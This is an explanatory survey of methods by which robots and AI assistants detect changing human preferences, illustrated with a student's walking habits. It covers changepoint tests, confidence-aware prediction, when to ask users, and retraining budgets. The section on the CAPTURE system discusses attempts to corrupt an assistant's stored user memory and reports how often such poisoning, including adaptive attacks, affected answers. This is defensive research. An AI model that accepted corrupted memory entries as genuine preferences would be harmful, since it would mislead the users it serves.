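The calculation above assumes that the test's designer knew the student would switch to the gym. Suppose she switches to the café instead, going there on 80 per cent of her walks and to each of the other two places on 10 per cent. Café walks add nothing to the total, so the same test would raise an alarm only after a chance run of gym walks. This would take 60 walks on average.

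One remedy is to calculate the total for every possible set of new preferences and use the highest. This is easy with a short list of candidates. In the student's case, the test would need one total for the gym and one for the café, and could raise up to about twice as many false alarms as a single total would. If the possibilities are unlimited, the test generally has to reprocess old data at each step, so Xie and colleagues also describe versions that use only a limited window of past data. Another remedy averages over the possible new preferences instead of picking the best fit. A simpler alternative, a moving average that gives recent observations more weight, requires no knowledge of the new preferences.

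Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, estimate how long ago the last change happened. Their method keeps a probability for every possible run length, meaning the number of observations since the last change. After each new observation, it does the following:

- It calculates how likely the observation was under each run length, using only the data from that run.
- It multiplies each run length's probability by this likelihood and by the chance that no change occurred, and lengthens the run by one.
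- It collects the remaining probability, from the chance that a change did occur, into a new run of length zero.
- It rescales everything to add up to one and predicts the next observation from the weighted mixture of runs.

Suppose the student's record has 40 library walks, five gym walks and five café walks, and the model starts every run as if it had already seen one walk to each building. She then goes to the gym four times in a row. If the old run continues, the first of these walks has a probability of 6/53, or 11 per cent, and the later ones slightly more. If a new run began just before them, the probabilities are 33, 50, 60 and 67 per cent. The four walks together are therefore 194 times as likely under the new run as under the old one. With a 1 per cent chance of a change at each walk, the odds favour this change over no change by about two to one.

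The model doesn't need a list of new habits, and its predictions become less certain after a change because a new run has little data. But it treats each run's preferences as unrelated to all earlier ones, so it would relearn the student's library habit before every summer's exams. The chance of a change must also be set or estimated, as in the switching filter. Adams and MacKay demonstrated the method on measurements from a drilled well, stock returns and mining disasters, not on people's preferences.

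*Inferring Non-Stationary Human Preferences for Human-Agent Teams* (Hughes, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) instead describes a robot that monitors its own estimate of a human teammate's preferences. The robot estimates what the person values from short windows of behaviour and uses each estimate to update a probability distribution over possible preferences. If two successive distributions differ sharply, it infers a change of intent. In a simulated environment, the method tracked changing preferences and identified changes of intent, and a robot teammate could use the results to improve the team's performance.

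Short windows make this kind of comparison noisy. The student's library share in a window of five autumn walks has a random error of 18 percentage points, so two windows can differ a lot even if she hasn't changed. Gradual drift is also hard to detect, because each belief may differ only slightly from the last. Hughes and colleagues allow for both gradual and sudden changes. Their running estimate can follow a slow drift even if no single step is large enough to flag.

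### When no known goal explains the behaviour

All these tests look for a change in how often a person picks known options. A person may also do something that fits none of the goals in the model. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018), Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues address this by having a robot estimate how much to trust its model of the person. In that model, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q measures how well the action serves the assumed goal. Researchers usually treat β as the person's rationality and fix it in advance, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in the model and update it with Bayes' rule.

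Suppose one of two steps is better for the goal by 2 units of Q. The model gives that step a probability of 88 per cent when β is 1, but only 55 per cent when β is 0.1. The worse step is therefore 3.8 times as likely under the lower value, so if the person takes it, the robot's confidence falls and it spreads its predictions over more places. Older observations gradually lose influence, so confidence can recover.

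The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a small drone flying through the same space. In one setting, the walkers avoided a coffee spill that the drone's model did not include. The drone that updated its confidence almost always kept a safe distance, whereas drones with fixed high or low confidence came closer and took longer. In another setting, people walked to two known goals and then to an unknown one. All three drones were about equally safe, but the one that updated its confidence was several seconds faster. Because the walks were recordings, the people could not react to the drone.

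Later work applies the idea to more people and other tasks. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) estimates goals and confidence together for several people at once, 125 times a second, and tests the method on a real robot. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to a robot arm that people correct by hand. In one example, a person pushes the arm down to keep a cup close to the table, but the robot's list of things people might care about doesn't include distance from the table, so its confidence is low under every explanation it has.

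An outdated prior is a different problem from a missing goal. When the student walks straight to the gym in January, the gym is on the model's list of goals, and her steps fit that goal very well. The outdated prior only makes the model slower to infer the right goal, and the model's confidence may never fall. A robot that monitors only its confidence could therefore miss a complete reversal of her preferences.

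If she takes up swimming and the pool is not on the list, more evidence can raise the probability the model gives to a wrong goal. Suppose each step towards the pool has a probability of 20 per cent if she is going to the gym and 2 per cent if she is going to the library. After three steps, the evidence favours the gym by 1,000 to 1, which outweighs the eight-to-one prior for the library. Leaving the café aside, the model now gives the gym a probability of over 99 per cent. Yet her steps are a poor fit even for the gym, since someone going there would take the expected step perhaps nine times in ten. The goal probabilities don't show this poor fit because they only compare listed goals with one another. Ghose and colleagues' kitchen robot checks whether any recipe fits, but it treats a misfit as a switch to another listed recipe.

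Low confidence does not prove that a goal is missing from the robot's list. Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot can mistake a missing goal for slight noise in a person's behaviour, especially if the goals on its list can explain almost any single action. The robot may need to observe many varied actions before no goal on the list can explain them all.

### A changed mind or a corrupted memory

An assistant that keeps notes on its users can check what they write for evidence that their preferences have changed. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* prompts a language model to check each piece of feedback for signs of a change, such as "but now" or "no longer like". The prompt excludes conditional preferences, such as liking something when tired. A check like this would miss the unstated changes in HorizonBench. It also relies on the feedback being authentic.

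*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) does not assume that a statement contradicting an assistant's memory is a change of mind. The statement may instead apply only to one situation, be sarcastic, or come from somebody trying to corrupt the memory. The paper's system, also called CAPTURE, first extracts the claim, its scope, how long it is meant to last and where it came from. A network that accounts for the time between messages then chooses whether to keep the old preference, add a new one, narrow the old one to certain situations, replace it, quarantine the claim or ask the user. The system asks when its probabilities for these actions are too evenly spread, with a target of at most one question per 12 interactions.

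The memory has three layers, for stable preferences, situational preferences and passing goals. Without fresh support, confidence in an entry halves in about 69 days for a stable preference, 7 days for a situational one and a day and a half for a passing goal. Replacing a stable preference takes repeated evidence. A quarantined claim cannot influence any answer, and the system deletes it after about 14 days unless something corroborates it.

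The researchers built a benchmark of 2,400 simulated conversations and held back 480 for testing. The conversations include real changes, harmless noise and corrupted entries. The table compares CAPTURE with four alternatives.

| System | Real changes followed | Noise accepted as a change | Corruption attempts that affected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours recent entries | 85.7% | 41.2% | 51.6% |
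| Replaces any contradicted entry | 81.5% | 24.1% | 34.8% |
| Trusts only the user's own channel | 74.1% | 19.6% | 20.0% |
| Transformer trained on the same labels | 82.1% | 12.4% | 15.9% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 8.9% | 11.5% |

CAPTURE scores about two points lower on real changes than the system that favours recent entries, but it is far better at ignoring everything else. The transformer performs almost as well as CAPTURE, so most of the gain over the simpler rules seems to come from training on labelled examples, and less from the layered memory. When attackers adapted to the defence, their success rate against CAPTURE rose to 24.7 per cent, compared with 22.1 per cent for the system that trusts only the user's channel, a difference that could be due to chance.

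Since CAPTURE learned from the same generator that produced the test conversations, Hossain and colleagues also tested it on other data without retraining. On HorizonBench, which contains no corruption, it scored 0.72 for resolving contradictions, compared with 0.65 for replacing contradicted entries and 0.58 for favouring recent ones. On a separate measure of belief revision, it scored about the same as favouring recent entries (0.78 against 0.79). They also replayed the histories of 40 people who had used an assistant for two to three weeks, and CAPTURE kept most of its lead. But the replay used stored labels to answer the system's questions without error, and real users would sometimes answer wrongly.

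### Responding to an alarm

The mildest response to an alarm is to ask the person. Hossain and colleagues prove that asking is worthwhile if the penalty for asking plus the error rate of the answer is lower than the error rate without asking, where a mistake has a penalty of 1. If an assistant would be wrong 30 per cent of the time without asking and users misreport their preferences 5 per cent of the time, asking is worthwhile as long as its penalty is less than a quarter of the penalty for a mistake. People's answers to repeated questions are noisy, which raises the error rate of the answers.

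A false alarm interrupts the user unnecessarily. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, had people choose between replies to 500 dialogues in five languages. When a preference was well established, people chose the reply that acted on it 90 per cent of the time and one that asked for information or confirmation 4 per cent of the time. When the evidence was uncertain, they chose a reply that asked or confirmed 55 per cent of the time and one that acted directly 9 per cent of the time. The eight language models tested did not adjust enough. They mainly acted on the stored preference in 59 per cent of uncertain cases, and in 52 per cent of cases where the user had already revised it.

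A model that has no way to query the person can widen its prior or give less weight to its history. For the student with three destinations, the next table shows the extra log loss these options would incur compared with a model given her current preferences. The loss is measured on predictions made before the fork, over the 20 walks after an alarm. The first two priors in the table stay fixed, and the last two are updated after each walk.

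| Response | Alarm is false | She has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the autumn prior | 0 | 29.1 |
| Mix it half and half with even odds | 2.4 | 15.9 |
| Reduce the old record to the weight of 10 walks | 0.4 | 9.5 |
| Discard the record and start from even odds | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Discounting the record does very little harm if the alarm is false. Discarding it is better on average if more than about one alarm in five is real. However, discarding does little harm here only because the model has three shares to relearn. An assistant that discarded everything it knew about a user would also have to relearn every preference that hadn't changed, which is why *PEARL* forgets selectively.

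Retraining takes more time and computing power than any other response, and the old model stays in use until the new one is ready. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the decision as a trade-off between the resources retraining uses and the mistakes it would prevent. Retraining after a false alarm can also make predictions worse, if the new model learns from a small recent sample and loses older knowledge that still applied. *SPRInG* (2026) tries to limit this by training a personalised model only on interactions that look like real drift.

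Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, measured what happens when false alarms use up a limited number of retrainings. Each simulated stream had 10,000 cases, with a change after 5,000, and the limit was 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. One policy retrained when recent error passed a threshold. Another retrained when ADWIN, a test that compares average error in the older and newer parts of a window, found a difference. The third retrained on a fixed schedule. The table gives accuracy after the change for models that learned nothing between retrainings.

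| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

When retraining was fast, the error-threshold policy used its whole budget responding to noise before the change, leaving none for afterwards. ADWIN used too little of its budget when the change was gradual, only 30 per cent. The fixed schedule did best except when the change was recurring. In that case the error-threshold policy did better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

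When the models also made a small update after every case, all the policies reached about 77 per cent, as did never retraining. The experiment used simple linear classifiers that received the correct answer immediately after each prediction. An assistant that rarely learns what its user wanted could not update this way, so it would still depend on alarms, schedules or questions.
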